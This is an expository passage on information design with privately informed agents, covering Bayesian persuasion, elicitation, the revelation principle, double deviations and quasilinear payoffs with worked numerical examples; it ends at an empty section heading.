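# Optimal information design for agents with private types

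## What is information design, and what do the agents know?

Information design is a branch of economic theory about influencing what people do by choosing what they learn. Kamenica (2019) lists this alongside two more familiar ways of changing behaviour, which are altering incentives, by payment or threat, and making an action easier to carry out. An information designer controls only what other people find out about some uncertain fact, called the state, such as a defendant's guilt, a bank's solvency or next year's demand for a product. She cannot pay anyone, forbid anything or change the rules. Economists call the people who act on the information agents (or receivers, when there is only one).

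The problem gets harder when the agents know things the designer doesn't. For example, a firm knows its own costs, and a depositor has read the newspapers. The designer wants to tailor the information she gives each agent to what that agent privately knows. To do that, she may have to ask the agents what they know, and all she can offer for an honest answer is more information.

### The prosecutor and the judge

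The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A defendant is either guilty or innocent. The prosecutor and the judge start with the same belief, called the prior, that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent and 0 for a mistake, so she convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and is assumed to convict.) The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

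The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. By law, he must report the full result. Formally, the investigation is a signal, a rule that fixes the probability of each possible message in each state. If he investigates nothing, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she acquits everybody. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts all the guilty and nobody else, which is 30 percent of defendants.

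He can do better than either. His best investigation has two possible messages, *g* and *i*. A guilty defendant always produces *g*. An innocent one produces *g* with probability 3/7 and *i* with probability 4/7. The judge knows all this, and when she sees *g* she revises her belief by Bayes's rule, dividing the probability of guilt together with *g* by the total probability of *g*:

Pr(guilty | *g*) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

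The judge's revised belief is her posterior. After *g* it is 0.5, and she convicts. After *i* she is certain the defendant is innocent and acquits. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation returns *g* for the 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still has no reason to act differently.

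At most 60 of the 100 defendants can be convicted, because a rational judge convicts on a message only if at least half the defendants who produce it are guilty, and only 30 defendants are guilty. The judge gains nothing, because she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts. That is 70 correct verdicts in total, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

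The prosecutor's only constraint is that the judge's posteriors must average to the prior, a condition Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. In the example, the posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 equals the prior of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it. The prosecutor can therefore choose a distribution of posteriors with mean 0.3 directly, without considering which witnesses or laboratory tests would produce it.

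If we relabel *g* as "convict" and *i* as "acquit", the judge gets the same information, now as a recommendation that is in her interest to follow. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that such a relabelling is always possible, so a designer loses nothing by only making recommendations that the agent wants to follow.

### Commitment

The prosecutor's success depends on committing to an investigation before he knows its result and being unable to misreport that result afterwards. If he could look at the evidence and then say whatever he liked, he would say *g* every time, the judge would learn nothing, and she would go back to acquitting everyone.

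Information design differs from theories of cheap talk and signalling because the designer commits to a rule in advance, whereas in those theories an informed party decides what to say after learning the facts. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, stress that the designer commits before the state and the agents' private information are realised. She need not ever see the state herself, because her messages only have to depend on it, just as a doctor can choose a diagnostic test without knowing what the patient has.

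Kamenica and Gentzkow give three settings in which the sender can plausibly commit to what he will disclose. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, some schools settle on a coarse grading policy, and researchers must register the design of a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. Commitment is harder to justify in many other settings. The model is still useful there, because Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender's gain with commitment is an upper bound on his gain in any other communication game.

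The common prior is a separate assumption that people sometimes relax. For instance, *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the prior and faces a judge who does.

### Three designers

The judge had no information of her own, but Bergemann and Morris use an investment example to show what happens when the receiver does. A government wants a firm to invest, and the state is good or bad with equal probability. The firm earns 0 if it stays out. Investing earns it *x* in the good state, where *x* is between 0 and 1, and a loss of 1 in the bad state. A firm with no information of its own stays out unless the government tells it something about the state. The government's best rule for such a firm works like the prosecutor's. It always recommends investing in the good state, and recommends it with probability *x* in the bad state. If *x*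 is 0.9, the firm invests 95 percent of the time.

Now suppose the firm has a private clue about the state that is right with probability 0.7. An agent's type is what he privately knows, so the firm is either a good-news type or a bad-news type. What the government can achieve depends on its access to the firm's type, and there are three cases.

An *omniscient* designer already knows the agents' private information. This can be realistic. Bergemann and Morris (2016) point out in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* that a bank regulator may well know what depositors have read in the papers and public reports. In the investment example, a good-news firm would invest anyway, so an omniscient government tells it nothing. A bad-news firm thinks the good state has probability 0.3. If the government always recommends investing in the good state and does so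 with probability *p* in the bad state, this firm will follow the recommendation as long as 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × *p* is at least 0, so *p* can be as high as about 0.39. Averaged over types and states, the firm invests 78.5 percent of the time. The firm's own information considerably reduces the government's influence.

A designer *with elicitation* doesn't know the agent's type but can ask. If this government used the omniscient rule, the good-news firm would lie, because claiming bad news gets it a recommendation that steers it away from most bad states, while telling the truth gets it no information. With these numbers, the government does best to give both types the same rule, the one the bad-news firm is just willing to follow. The probability of investment falls to about 69 percent.

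A designer *without elicitation* can neither see the type nor ask about it, so her messages can depend only on the state. People often call this public persuasion. The word "public" is a little misleading when there are several agents, since each still receives his message in private. It means only that the messages are not tailored to anyone's type. In the investment example she also reaches 69 percent, because the best rule with elicitation never used the answers.

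That tie breaks when Bergemann and Morris add a third action, a small investment with a lower payoff and a smaller possible loss. A designer who can't elicit the firm's type can then bring about strictly fewer outcomes than one who can. This is because a designer who asks reveals only her recommendation for the type the firm reports, while a designer who can't ask must in effect publish a list of recommendations for every type, which the firm can read in full. A good-news firm told to invest might notice that the recommendation for the bad-news type is to stay out, and cut its investment to the small one.

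### Where the theory came from

The idea of a mediator who privately recommends actions is older than persuasion and goes back to Robert Aumann's 1974 concept of correlated equilibrium. Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* illustrates it with a two-player game in which each player can be tough or soft. If both are soft, each gets 4. If one is tough and the other soft, the tough player gets 5 and the soft one gets 1. If both are tough, each gets 0. Both playing soft is not stable, since either would switch to tough. Tossing a coin to decide who gets to be tough gives each player 3 on average. A mediator can raise this to 3.33 by picking one of the three outcomes other than both being tough, each with probability 1/3, and telling each player only that player's own part. A player told to be soft thinks the other is equally likely to be soft or tough, expects 2.5 from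 either action, and so is willing to comply. A player told to be tough knows the other is soft and prefers to comply. The game has no uncertain state, so the gain comes entirely from what each player does not know about the other's instructions.

Myerson's *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982) extended the analysis of mediators to settings where people have private information as well as private decisions. His Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), describes the revelation principle, which made such problems manageable. It states that a trustworthy mediator can reproduce whatever rational people would do in equilibrium under any institution, using a plan under which everyone reports honestly and does as told.

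Forges (1993), in *Five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete information*, showed that the existing definitions of correlated equilibrium for players with private information were not equivalent. She returned to the subject in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006) because of a mistake in the first paper. Three of her definitions match the three designers above. In one, the mediator knows the players' types, in another the mediator must ask for them, and in the third the mediator cannot ask. But her mediators had no information of their own and only passed around what the players collectively knew.

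Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender, by contrast, has information that nobody else has and a single listener. Bergemann and Morris (2016) connected the two lines of research in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, which characterises every outcome that could arise in a game whose players might receive additional signals. A designer with her own information and several listeners can then choose the outcome she likes best from that set.

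### The model

In most of this work, an agent's type is information about the state, so a designer who knows the state understands every agent's situation at least as well as the agent does. In *Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2023), the type instead affects the agent's payoff directly, as a firm's production cost does, and knowing the state does not reveal it.

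There are finitely many agents, *i* = 1, …, *n*, and agent *i* has a type θᵢ from a finite set Θᵢ. A type profile θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ) lists every agent's type and occurs with probability φ(θ). The state ω is a number between 0 and 1 (any bounded range can be rescaled to this interval). Its distribution *F* has no mass points, meaning that no single value of ω has positive probability. The prosecutor's state has only two possible values, so it violates this condition, which is why he needed a 3/7 lottery over innocent defendants.

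Types may be correlated with each other, but they are independent of the state. For example, two firms that buy the same raw material may have similar costs, so each can infer something about the other's cost from its own, but nothing about demand.

A recommendation mechanism μ assigns to each type profile θ and state ω a probability distribution μ^θ(· | ω) over action profiles *a* = (a₁, …, aₙ). Events run as follows:

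1. The designer commits to μ, and everyone knows it.
2. Chance determines ω and θ. Each agent learns his own θᵢ and nothing else.
3. Each agent reports a type, truthfully or not.
4. The designer draws an action profile from μ, using the reported types and the true state, and tells agent *i* only his own part aᵢ.
5. Each agent chooses an action, which need not be the one she recommended.

Agent *i*'s payoff uᵢ(a, ω, θ) may depend on everybody's actions and types. So may the designer's payoff v(a, ω, θ). Both are linear in ω. When the agents report honestly and do as she recommends, the designer's expected payoff is

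Σ_θ φ(θ) ∫ ∫ v(a, ω, θ) dμ^θ(a | ω) dF(ω),

that is, her payoff averaged over type profiles, states and any randomness in the recommendations. She chooses μ to make this as large as possible, subject to the condition that no agent can gain by lying, by disobeying, or by doing both.

In Candogan and Strack's example, two firms each produce 0, 1 or 2 units of the same good. Demand is 4 + 8ω, with every value of ω equally likely, and the price is demand minus total output. Each firm's cost per unit is 4 or 6, with equal probability, and only that firm knows which. A firm's best output depends heavily on demand. At ω = 0.1, demand is 4.8, and even a low-cost firm with no competition would lose money on a single unit. At ω = 0.9, demand is 11.2, and a high-cost firm does best to produce two units even when its rival does the same.

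Neither firm sees ω. A mediator who does can ask both firms for their costs and then privately suggest an output to each. A firm that hears "produce two" learns that demand is probably high. It may also learn something about its rival's suggested output, and it has to weigh both before deciding whether to follow the suggestion.

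## When will agents report their types truthfully and follow the recommendations?

The mediator between the two firms could ask for their costs and suggest outputs, send each firm a questionnaire about its plans, publish a vague demand forecast, or send private messages and let the firms work out what they mean. The revelation principle makes the search for the best rule manageable. She only needs to consider rules under which the firms report their costs honestly and follow her recommendations, because these can reproduce any equilibrium of any such scheme.

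### Replacing a scheme with recommendations

Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) describe the general case in *Interacting mechanisms*. Each agent sends the designer any report the scheme allows. The designer's rule then draws a private message for each agent, with probabilities that depend on all the reports, and the agents act. An agent's plan fixes the report he sends given his type and the action he takes after each message. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing his plan while the others keep theirs.

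The designer can replace this scheme as follows:

1. She asks each agent for his type.
2. She works out which report an agent of that type would have sent in the old scheme, runs the old rule on those reports, and keeps the resulting messages to herself.
3. She works out which action an agent of that type would have taken after his message, and recommends it to him.

If everyone is honest and complies, the same actions follow with the same probabilities as before, so nobody's payoff changes.

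Honesty and compliance are an equilibrium. Suppose an agent of type θᵢ could gain by claiming to be type θ′ᵢ and then responding to the recommendation in some way of his own. In the old scheme, he could have gained just as much by sending the report that type θ′ᵢ sends, working out what type θ′ᵢ would do after the message, and treating that action as his recommendation. This is impossible because the old plans were an equilibrium.

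The converse follows directly, because a recommendation mechanism that agents want to follow is itself one of the possible schemes. Forges and colleagues point out that Myerson's 1982 paper states the principle only for the designer's best outcome, but its proof shows that such mechanisms can achieve the same set of outcomes as all possible schemes.

Unlike Myerson's mediator, the designer here can use the state. Forges and colleagues handle this by adding a fictitious agent, nature, who knows the state, takes no action and gets the same payoff whatever happens. Nature has no reason to lie, so the designer can treat the state as one more honest report. The revelation principle assumes that the agents play the equilibrium the designer prefers, and Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, proves that it does not hold in general without that assumption.

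### Why merging messages is safe

A recommendation usually tells an agent less than the original message did. Suppose he chose action *a* after both message m₁ and message m₂ in the old scheme, but hears only "choose *a*" in both cases under the new one. Could he now prefer some other action *b*?

It could not. Write g(m) for his average gain from switching from *a* to *b* after message m. He was willing to choose *a* after either message, so g(m₁) and g(m₂) are both zero or negative. After the merged message, his average gain from switching has the same sign as

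Pr(m₁) · g(m₁) + Pr(m₂) · g(m₂),

which is also zero or negative. For example, suppose the judge convicts after one message that puts the probability of guilt at 0.6 and after another that puts it at 0.9. If the two messages are equally likely, merging them puts it at 0.75, and she still convicts. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same sum for a sender who can also shift the receiver's initial belief through framing. The argument goes through because the receiver brings the same shifted belief to both messages.

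The argument does need agents who average correctly. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) notes that biased updating can break the revelation principle, because a biased agent's belief after a merged message need not be the average of his beliefs after the separate ones. (It goes on to prove that the principle survives in its own model of a biased receiver.)

When types are private, merging also makes lying less attractive. Suppose that ω is uniform on [0, 1] and that acting earns an agent ω minus his cost, which only he knows. The designer tells anyone who reports a cost of 0.5 the exact value of ω. An honest agent with that cost acts when ω is at least 0.5. An agent whose cost is really 0.8 could report 0.5, learn ω, and act only when it exceeds 0.8, which earns him 0.02 on average. If the designer instead says only "act" when ω is at least 0.5 and "don't act" otherwise, the honest agent does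 the same as before. But when the liar hears "act", he learns only that ω is at least 0.5. Its average is then 0.75, which is below his cost, so he gains nothing by lying.

### The incentive constraint

We can therefore restrict attention to recommendation mechanisms and ask which of them make honesty and compliance worthwhile. An agent can deviate by choosing a false report θ′ᵢ and a function σᵢ from recommended actions to chosen actions. If he means to produce one unit whenever he hears "two", for instance, then σᵢ(2) = 1. Candogan and Strack put all the possible deviations into one condition. A mechanism μ is incentive compatible if, for every agent *i*, every true type θᵢ and every report θ′ᵢ,

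Σ_θ₋ᵢ φ(θ) ∫ ∫ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω, θ) dμ^θ(a | ω) dF(ω)

≥ max_σᵢ Σ_θ₋ᵢ φ(θ) ∫ ∫ uᵢ(σᵢ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, ω, θ) dμ^(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)(a | ω) dF(ω).

The subscript −*i* stands for everyone except agent *i*. The first line is agent *i*'s payoff from reporting truthfully and following the recommendations, summed over the other agents' types. The second line is the most he can get if he reports θ′ᵢ. Both sides are multiplied by the probability of his own type, which doesn't affect the comparison.

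The lines differ only because the false report changes the distribution from which the designer draws her recommendations and σᵢ changes what the agent does with his own recommendation. His payoff and his beliefs about the other agents' types, which may be correlated with his own, still depend on his true type. The other agents report truthfully and follow their recommendations on both lines, so his false report affects their actions only through what the designer recommends to them.

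With three possible outputs, each firm has 3³ = 27 functions σᵢ to choose from for each report. The firm can find the best one by considering "none", "one" and "two" separately, working out what each recommendation would reveal after that report and which output would then be best.

Obedience is the special case in which the report is true, θ′ᵢ = θᵢ. The agent then faces the intended recommendations and can only decide how to react to them. If there are finitely many actions, he can do no better than comply if and only if, for every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative *b*,

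Σ_θ₋ᵢ φ(θ) Σ_a₋ᵢ ∫ [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω, θ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ, ω, θ)] μ^θ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | ω) dF(ω) ≥ 0.

In words, an agent who is recommended aᵢ must have no better choice than aᵢ. Bergemann and Morris observe that we don't need to divide by the probability of hearing aᵢ, since that probability is the same whether or not he complies. The condition is therefore linear in the probabilities the designer chooses.

The judge has no type to report, so the prosecutor only has to satisfy obedience, meaning that she is willing to follow each recommendation. Under his best investigation, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting when the recommendation is "convict", so the obedience condition holds with equality.

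### Lying and disobeying at the same time

A mechanism must ensure that no agent gains by lying about their type and then disobeying the recommendation, which economists call a double deviation. A mechanism can fail this test even if no agent gains by lying and then complying, or by reporting honestly and then disobeying.

Suppose ω is uniform on [0, 1] and there is one agent, who either acts or doesn't. Type A earns ω − 0.5 from acting, type B earns 0.5 − ω, and both earn 0 from not acting. For example, the agent could be a shop deciding whether to order extra stock, where A sells umbrellas, B sells sun cream, and ω measures how wet next summer will be. If the agent reports A, the designer recommends acting when ω is at least 0.5 and not acting otherwise. She tells nothing to an agent who reports B.

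An honest type A complies. After "act", ω averages 0.75 and acting earns him 0.25. After "don't act", it averages 0.25 and acting would lose him 0.25. Each message comes half the time, so he earns 0.125 on average, whereas claiming to be B would leave him uninformed and earn him 0. An honest type B knows only that ω averages 0.5, so he expects 0 whatever he does. If he claims to be A, he has four possible plans:

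| B's plan after claiming to be A | He acts when | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | ω is at least 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Always act | always | 0 |
| Never act | never | 0 |
| Do the opposite | ω is below 0.5 | 0.125 |

The mechanism is not incentive compatible, because B can gain by lying about his type and then doing the opposite of what is recommended. Advice for an umbrella seller is just as useful to a sun-cream seller who reverses it. The maximum over σᵢ in the incentive constraint is therefore 0.125, while honesty earns B 0. The first row alone doesn't show this gain, because lying earns him −0.125 there.

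Double deviations do not always matter. Bergemann and Morris prove that they add no further constraints in their original investment example, which has one firm, two states and two actions. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) shows a related result for a receiver who has two actions and a private cost *r*, and who earns ω − *r* from acting. Such a receiver never benefits from doing the opposite of what the sender recommends.

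This is because everyone in their model prefers to act when ω is high. A recommendation to act is therefore better news about ω than a recommendation not to act, whichever cost the receiver has reported. If a receiver who lied about his cost would act even after "don't act", he would also act after "act", so always acting is at least as good for him as reversing the recommendations. If he wouldn't, never acting is at least as good. This reasoning doesn't apply to types A and B, who want to act in opposite states. It also fails with more than two actions, even if all types agree about which states are good. Bergemann and Morris find that double deviations impose extra constraints once the firm can make a small investment.

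In some models, an agent who lies about its type always does better by also disobeying the recommendation. Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel (2026), in *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination*, study platforms that collect private data from competing firms and sell them recommendations, as RealPage does with landlords. In one version, the firms choose quantities, and each firm's best output falls by one unit for each unit increase in its cost. Suppose a firm with a cost of 4 claims a cost of 5. The platform recommends the best output for a firm with a cost of 5, given what the recommendation reveals about demand and rivals. That information is equally valid for a firm with a cost of 4, so the lying firm's best response is to produce exactly one unit more than recommended. If it complied instead, its profit would be 0.5 lower. A designer who only considered liars who comply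 would therefore always underestimate how much firms gain by lying.

### Why information has to do the work of money

If the designer could charge money, a fee for type A's information would make truthful reporting an equilibrium in the umbrella example. The fee would have to be exactly 0.125, which leaves both types indifferent between telling the truth and lying. B would still lie if the fee were lower, and A would claim to be B if it were higher.

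Neither Candogan and Strack's designer nor the advisor in *The Capacity Cost of Informational Screening* (2026) can charge a fee. Without payments, even with one agent, a designer can punish a lie only by making the information less useful. Payments matter differently when agents compete. Bonatti and colleagues find that without them, a platform cannot pass on any information about rivals' types.

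This is very restrictive for the umbrella seller and the sun-cream seller. Either seller can claim to be the other, do the opposite of what the designer recommends, and earn exactly what the other earns. An incentive-compatible mechanism must therefore give both types the same average payoff. If the designer tells A whether ω is at least 0.5, A earns 0.125 on average. That is the most either seller could earn even if he knew ω exactly, so the designer has to tell B as well.

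A designer who knows the types needs only the obedience conditions. With a single agent, each of these conditions concerns only one type, so she can solve a separate persuasion problem for each type. A designer who has to ask for the types must also satisfy a condition for every pair of a true type and a false report. What she tells one type then limits what she can tell the others.

We can calculate the loss from this in the model of Kolotilin and colleagues. Suppose ω is uniform on [0, 1], the receiver's cost of acting is 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the sender only wants him to act. If she knows his cost, she recommends acting in the largest range of high states for which he will follow the recommendation. For a cost of 0.6, that range is ω above 0.2, where the state averages 0.6. For a cost of 0.8, it is ω above 0.6, where the state averages 0.8. The receiver acts with probability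 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, for an average of 0.6, and neither type gains anything in expectation.

If the sender can't observe the agent's cost, the low-cost type will lie. By claiming a cost of 0.8, he acts only when ω is above 0.6 and earns 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.08 instead of 0. He could earn no more if he knew ω exactly, so to keep him honest without changing the high-cost type's rule, the sender would have to give him that same rule. She does better by changing both rules.

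To find out how much better, we can use an analogy that Kolotilin and colleagues draw with ordinary trade. A receiver with cost *r* who reports r̂ and complies earns

p(r̂) − q(r̂) · r,

where q(r̂) is the probability that the sender recommends acting and p(r̂) is the average amount of ω he collects (counting 0 when he doesn't act). This is also the profit of a seller with cost *r* who makes a sale with probability q and receives an average payment of p. Here p does the job of money, but the sender can't set it freely. If the receiver acts with probability q, he collects the most when he acts in the highest states, and with a uniform ω this comes to q − q²/2.

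Write q₆ and q₈ for the probabilities that the low-cost and high-cost types act. The high-cost type complies only if his p is at least 0.8 q₈, so a low-cost type who imitates him earns at least 0.2 q₈. Honesty earns the low-cost type at most q₆ − q₆²/2 − 0.6 q₆. He will therefore be honest only if

0.2 q₈ ≤ 0.4 q₆ − q₆²/2.

The average probability of acting, (q₆ + q₈)/2, is therefore at most 1.5 q₆ − 1.25 q₆². This bound reaches its maximum of 0.45 at q₆ = 0.6.

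When the sender has to ask the agent for his type, she can get him to act with an average probability of 0.45, down from 0.6 if she knew it. She recommends acting to the low-cost type when ω is above 0.4, and to the high-cost type when ω is between 0.65 and 0.95. The low-cost type earns 0.06 whether he is honest or claims the higher cost. The high-cost type earns 0 if he is honest and follows the recommendation, and he can't earn more by lying, disobeying or both.

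The sender tells the high-cost type "don't act" in the very best states, above 0.95, to keep the low-cost type from lying. The sender could instead recommend that the high-cost type act whenever ω is above 0.7, which would happen just as often and which he would prefer. But the low-cost type would then lie, because claiming the higher cost would earn him 0.075 instead of 0.06.

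## Why does it help that payoffs are linear in the state?

For each pair of costs the two firms report, the mediator must choose the probability of suggesting each of nine output pairs at every level of demand between 4 and 12. Because payoffs are linear in demand, she can reduce this choice to two numbers for each output pair and each pair of reported costs: how often she suggests those outputs, and the average demand when she does.

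### Which payoffs qualify

A payoff is quasilinear in the state if it is a multiple of ω plus a term that doesn't depend on ω. Candogan and Strack assume this for every agent *i* and for the designer:

uᵢ(a, ω, θ) = uᵢ₁(a, θ) · ω + uᵢ₂(a, θ)

v(a, ω, θ) = v₁(a, θ) · ω + v₂(a, θ)

The functions uᵢ₁, uᵢ₂, v₁ and v₂ must be continuous in the actions but can otherwise take any form. The umbrella seller's payoff from acting has u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −0.5, and the sun-cream seller's has u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 0.5.

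The two firms' profits qualify. Firm 1 sells a₁ units at a price of 4 + 8ω − a₁ − a₂ and pays θ₁ for each, so it earns

8a₁ · ω + a₁(4 − a₁ − a₂ − θ₁).

The outputs multiply each other, but ω appears only once, to the first power. If the mediator cares about consumer surplus, which is (a₁ + a₂)²/2 in this market, its payoff is also linear in ω, with v₁ = 0.

In another of Candogan and Strack's examples, a buyer knows his own taste θ for a good but not its quality ω. The first unit is worth 4(θ + ω) to him and the second 3(θ + ω), and each costs 10/3, so his payoff from buying two units is 7ω + 7θ − 20/3.

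In auction and contract design, "quasilinear" means that a person's payoff is the value of the outcome plus or minus the money that changes hands. Here there are no payments, and the payoff is linear in the state ω instead. The two assumptions have a similar effect, because a person whose payoff is linear in money cares only about his average payment, just as a person whose payoff is linear in ω cares only about the average ω.

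Let ω be the value of a company next year, and consider an investor who can either buy the company or lend it 0.5. Owning the company is worth ω, but the loan repays the smaller of ω and 0.5, which is not linear in ω. Suppose the investor could receive a message that the company will certainly be worth 0.5, or a message that it will be worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. Owning the company is worth 0.5 on average in both cases. But the loan repays 0.5 after the first message and only 0.25 on average after the second, so the investor needs to know more than the average of ω.

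A payoff that is nonlinear in the state isn't always a problem. If every payoff were linear in ω², we could call ω² the state. Candogan and Strack point out that any other transformation works too, as long as the transformed state has a density and everyone's payoff is linear in it. This doesn't work for the investor, because the payoffs from his two options depend on two different functions of ω. A loss of (a − ω)² from choosing *a* isn't a problem either. It expands to a² − 2aω + ω², and the average of ω² is the same whatever the designer recommends and whatever the agent does, so we can drop that term and the rest is linear in ω.

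*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) treats a person who maximises his expected payoff as caring only about the average state if and only if his payoff is linear in the state, so linearity is also necessary for the average to be all that matters to him.

### Two numbers for each recommendation

Take one profile of reported types θ and one action profile *a*, and suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many actions. Let p(a, θ) be the probability that the designer recommends *a* after these reports, and let z(a, θ) be that probability multiplied by the average state when she does so:

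p(a, θ) = ∫ μ^θ(a | ω) dF(ω)

z(a, θ) = ∫ ω · μ^θ(a | ω) dF(ω)

The ratio z/p is the posterior mean of an outsider who sees all the reports and all the recommendations. (For the receiver with a private cost, the last section followed Kolotilin and colleagues in writing *q* for the probability and *p* for what is now *z*.)

On the occasions when the designer recommends *a*, an agent earns u₁ω + u₂. Neither u₁ nor u₂ depends on ω, so we can take both outside the integral:

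∫ (u₁ · ω + u₂) μ^θ(a | ω) dF(ω) = u₁ · z(a, θ) + u₂ · p(a, θ)

The same goes for the designer's payoff. If the agent doesn't follow her recommendation, u₁ and u₂ change but *p* and *z* don't, because they depend only on when she makes the recommendation.

For example, suppose that both firms report a cost of 4, and that the mediator then suggests two units each with *p* = 0.5 and *z* = 0.35. That makes the average state 0.7. Firm 2 was honest and produces its two units. If firm 1 produces *b* units, its profit on these occasions is 8b · 0.35 + b(2 − b − θ₁) · 0.5, which comes to:

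| Firm 1's output | True cost 4 | True cost 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (as suggested) | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An honest firm does best to comply, and a firm that lied about a cost of 6 does best to produce one unit. We can work this out without knowing at which levels of demand the mediator suggests (2, 2). She might suggest it when ω is between 0.45 and 0.95, or she might instead suggest it when ω is between 0.25 and 0.35 or above 0.6. Both rules have the same *p* and *z*, so they give the same table.

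To find an agent's whole payoff from a plan, we add up over the recommendations and over the other agents' types. If agent *i* has type θᵢ, reports θ′ᵢ and responds to recommendations according to σᵢ, he gets

Σ_θ₋ᵢ φ(θ) Σ_a [uᵢ₁(σᵢ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, θ) · z(a, θ′) + uᵢ₂(σᵢ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, θ) · p(a, θ′)],

where θ′ is the profile in which he reports θ′ᵢ and everyone else is honest. Both sides of the incentive constraint have this form. The designer's own payoff is the sum of φ(θ)[v₁z + v₂p] over all type profiles and recommendations. Two mechanisms with the same *p* and *z* therefore give everybody the same payoffs and the same temptations.

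This only works because types are independent of the state. A liar faces the same *p* and *z* as the type he imitates, since they agree on how likely each state is. Suppose instead that most people believe ω is uniform, but one type is an optimist with private reasons to believe its density is 2ω. His probability of hearing a recommendation is then 2 ∫ ω · μ dF, or 2z. But his own version of *z* is 2 ∫ ω² · μ dF, which can differ between two rules with the same *p* and *z*.

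When the receiver's type is itself information about the state, Kolotilin and colleagues multiply his payoff by a ratio that measures how much more likely his type is in one state than in another. This ratio varies with ω, so a linear payoff generally stops being linear. The same difficulty arises in the model of Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*. Correlation between the agents' types preserves linearity, because it affects only the weights φ(θ).

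### Which averages a signal can produce

For any reports, the designer's probabilities *p* must add up to 1 and her *z*'s must add up to the average state. These conditions are enough if the state has only two possible values, as for the prosecutor, but not if it is continuous. Suppose ω is uniform on [0, 1], and the designer wants two equally likely messages with posterior means of 0.1 and 0.9. These average 0.5, as they should, but the highest half of the states averages only 0.75, so a message sent half the time can't have a posterior mean of 0.9.

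We can also see that this is impossible by considering an agent who earns ω − 0.7 from acting and 0 otherwise. With these messages, he would act half the time and gain 0.2 on average when he does, so his expected payoff would be 0.1. If he saw ω itself, his expected payoff would be only 0.045, and a message about ω can't help him more than seeing ω does.

We can turn this into a general condition with Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Let *h* be any convex function, and let *m* be the posterior mean after message *s*. Applying the inequality to the states in which the designer sends *s* gives

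E[h(ω) | s] ≥ h(E[ω | s]) = h(m).

If we then average over all messages, we get E[h(ω)] ≥ E[h(m)]. The payoff of an agent with cost *x* who acts only when it pays, max(0, ω − x), is a convex function of ω. So if *G* is the distribution of posterior means, then for every *x*

∫ max(0, m − x) dG(m) ≤ ∫ max(0, ω − x) dF(ω),

and *G* and *F* have the same mean. A distribution *G* that satisfies these conditions is a mean-preserving contraction of *F*. Pooling some of the mass of *F* at its average always produces one, since this leaves the overall mean alone and makes the distribution less spread out. (Some papers, including *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025), say instead that *G* majorizes *F*.) Every distribution of posterior means must therefore be a mean-preserving contraction of *F*.

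If the designer makes finitely many recommendations, we don't have to check every *x*. Number the recommendations from the highest posterior mean to the lowest. The condition is then that, for every *k*,

z₁ + … + z_k ≤ ∫ F⁻¹(x) dx, with *x* running from 1 − (p₁ + … + p_k) to 1,

with equality when *k* covers all the recommendations. F⁻¹(x) is the state that has probability *x* below it, so F⁻¹(0.9) is where the top tenth of states begins. The right-hand side is the total amount of ω in the top states whose combined probability is P = p₁ + … + p_k. For a uniform state it equals P − P²/2.

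The first *k* recommendations can't collect more ω than this, because they collect the most if the designer makes them in all the top states and nowhere else. If she sometimes makes a different recommendation in a top state, she has to make up the lost probability in a lower state, which reduces the total. *No Extra Signals Needed* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) uses the same rearrangement for a uniform state, starting from the bottom, to show that the lowest recommendations must collect at least A²/2 if their total probability is *A*.

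We only need to check one inequality for each *k*. The right-hand side, plotted against *P*, is a curve that rises more and more slowly, because each further slice of states is lower than the one before. The designer's recommendations form connected straight segments on the same graph, with a corner at each (p₁ + … + p_k, z₁ + … + z_k). If every corner is on or below the curve, so are the segments between them.

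We need to check every corner, though. With a uniform state, take posterior means of 0.9, 0.74 and 0.1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. They average 0.5, the prior mean, and the first inequality holds, since the first recommendation requires 0.09 and the top 10 percent of states contain 0.095. But the second inequality fails, since the first two recommendations together require 0.46 and the top 60 percent of states contain only 0.42.

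### Building the signal

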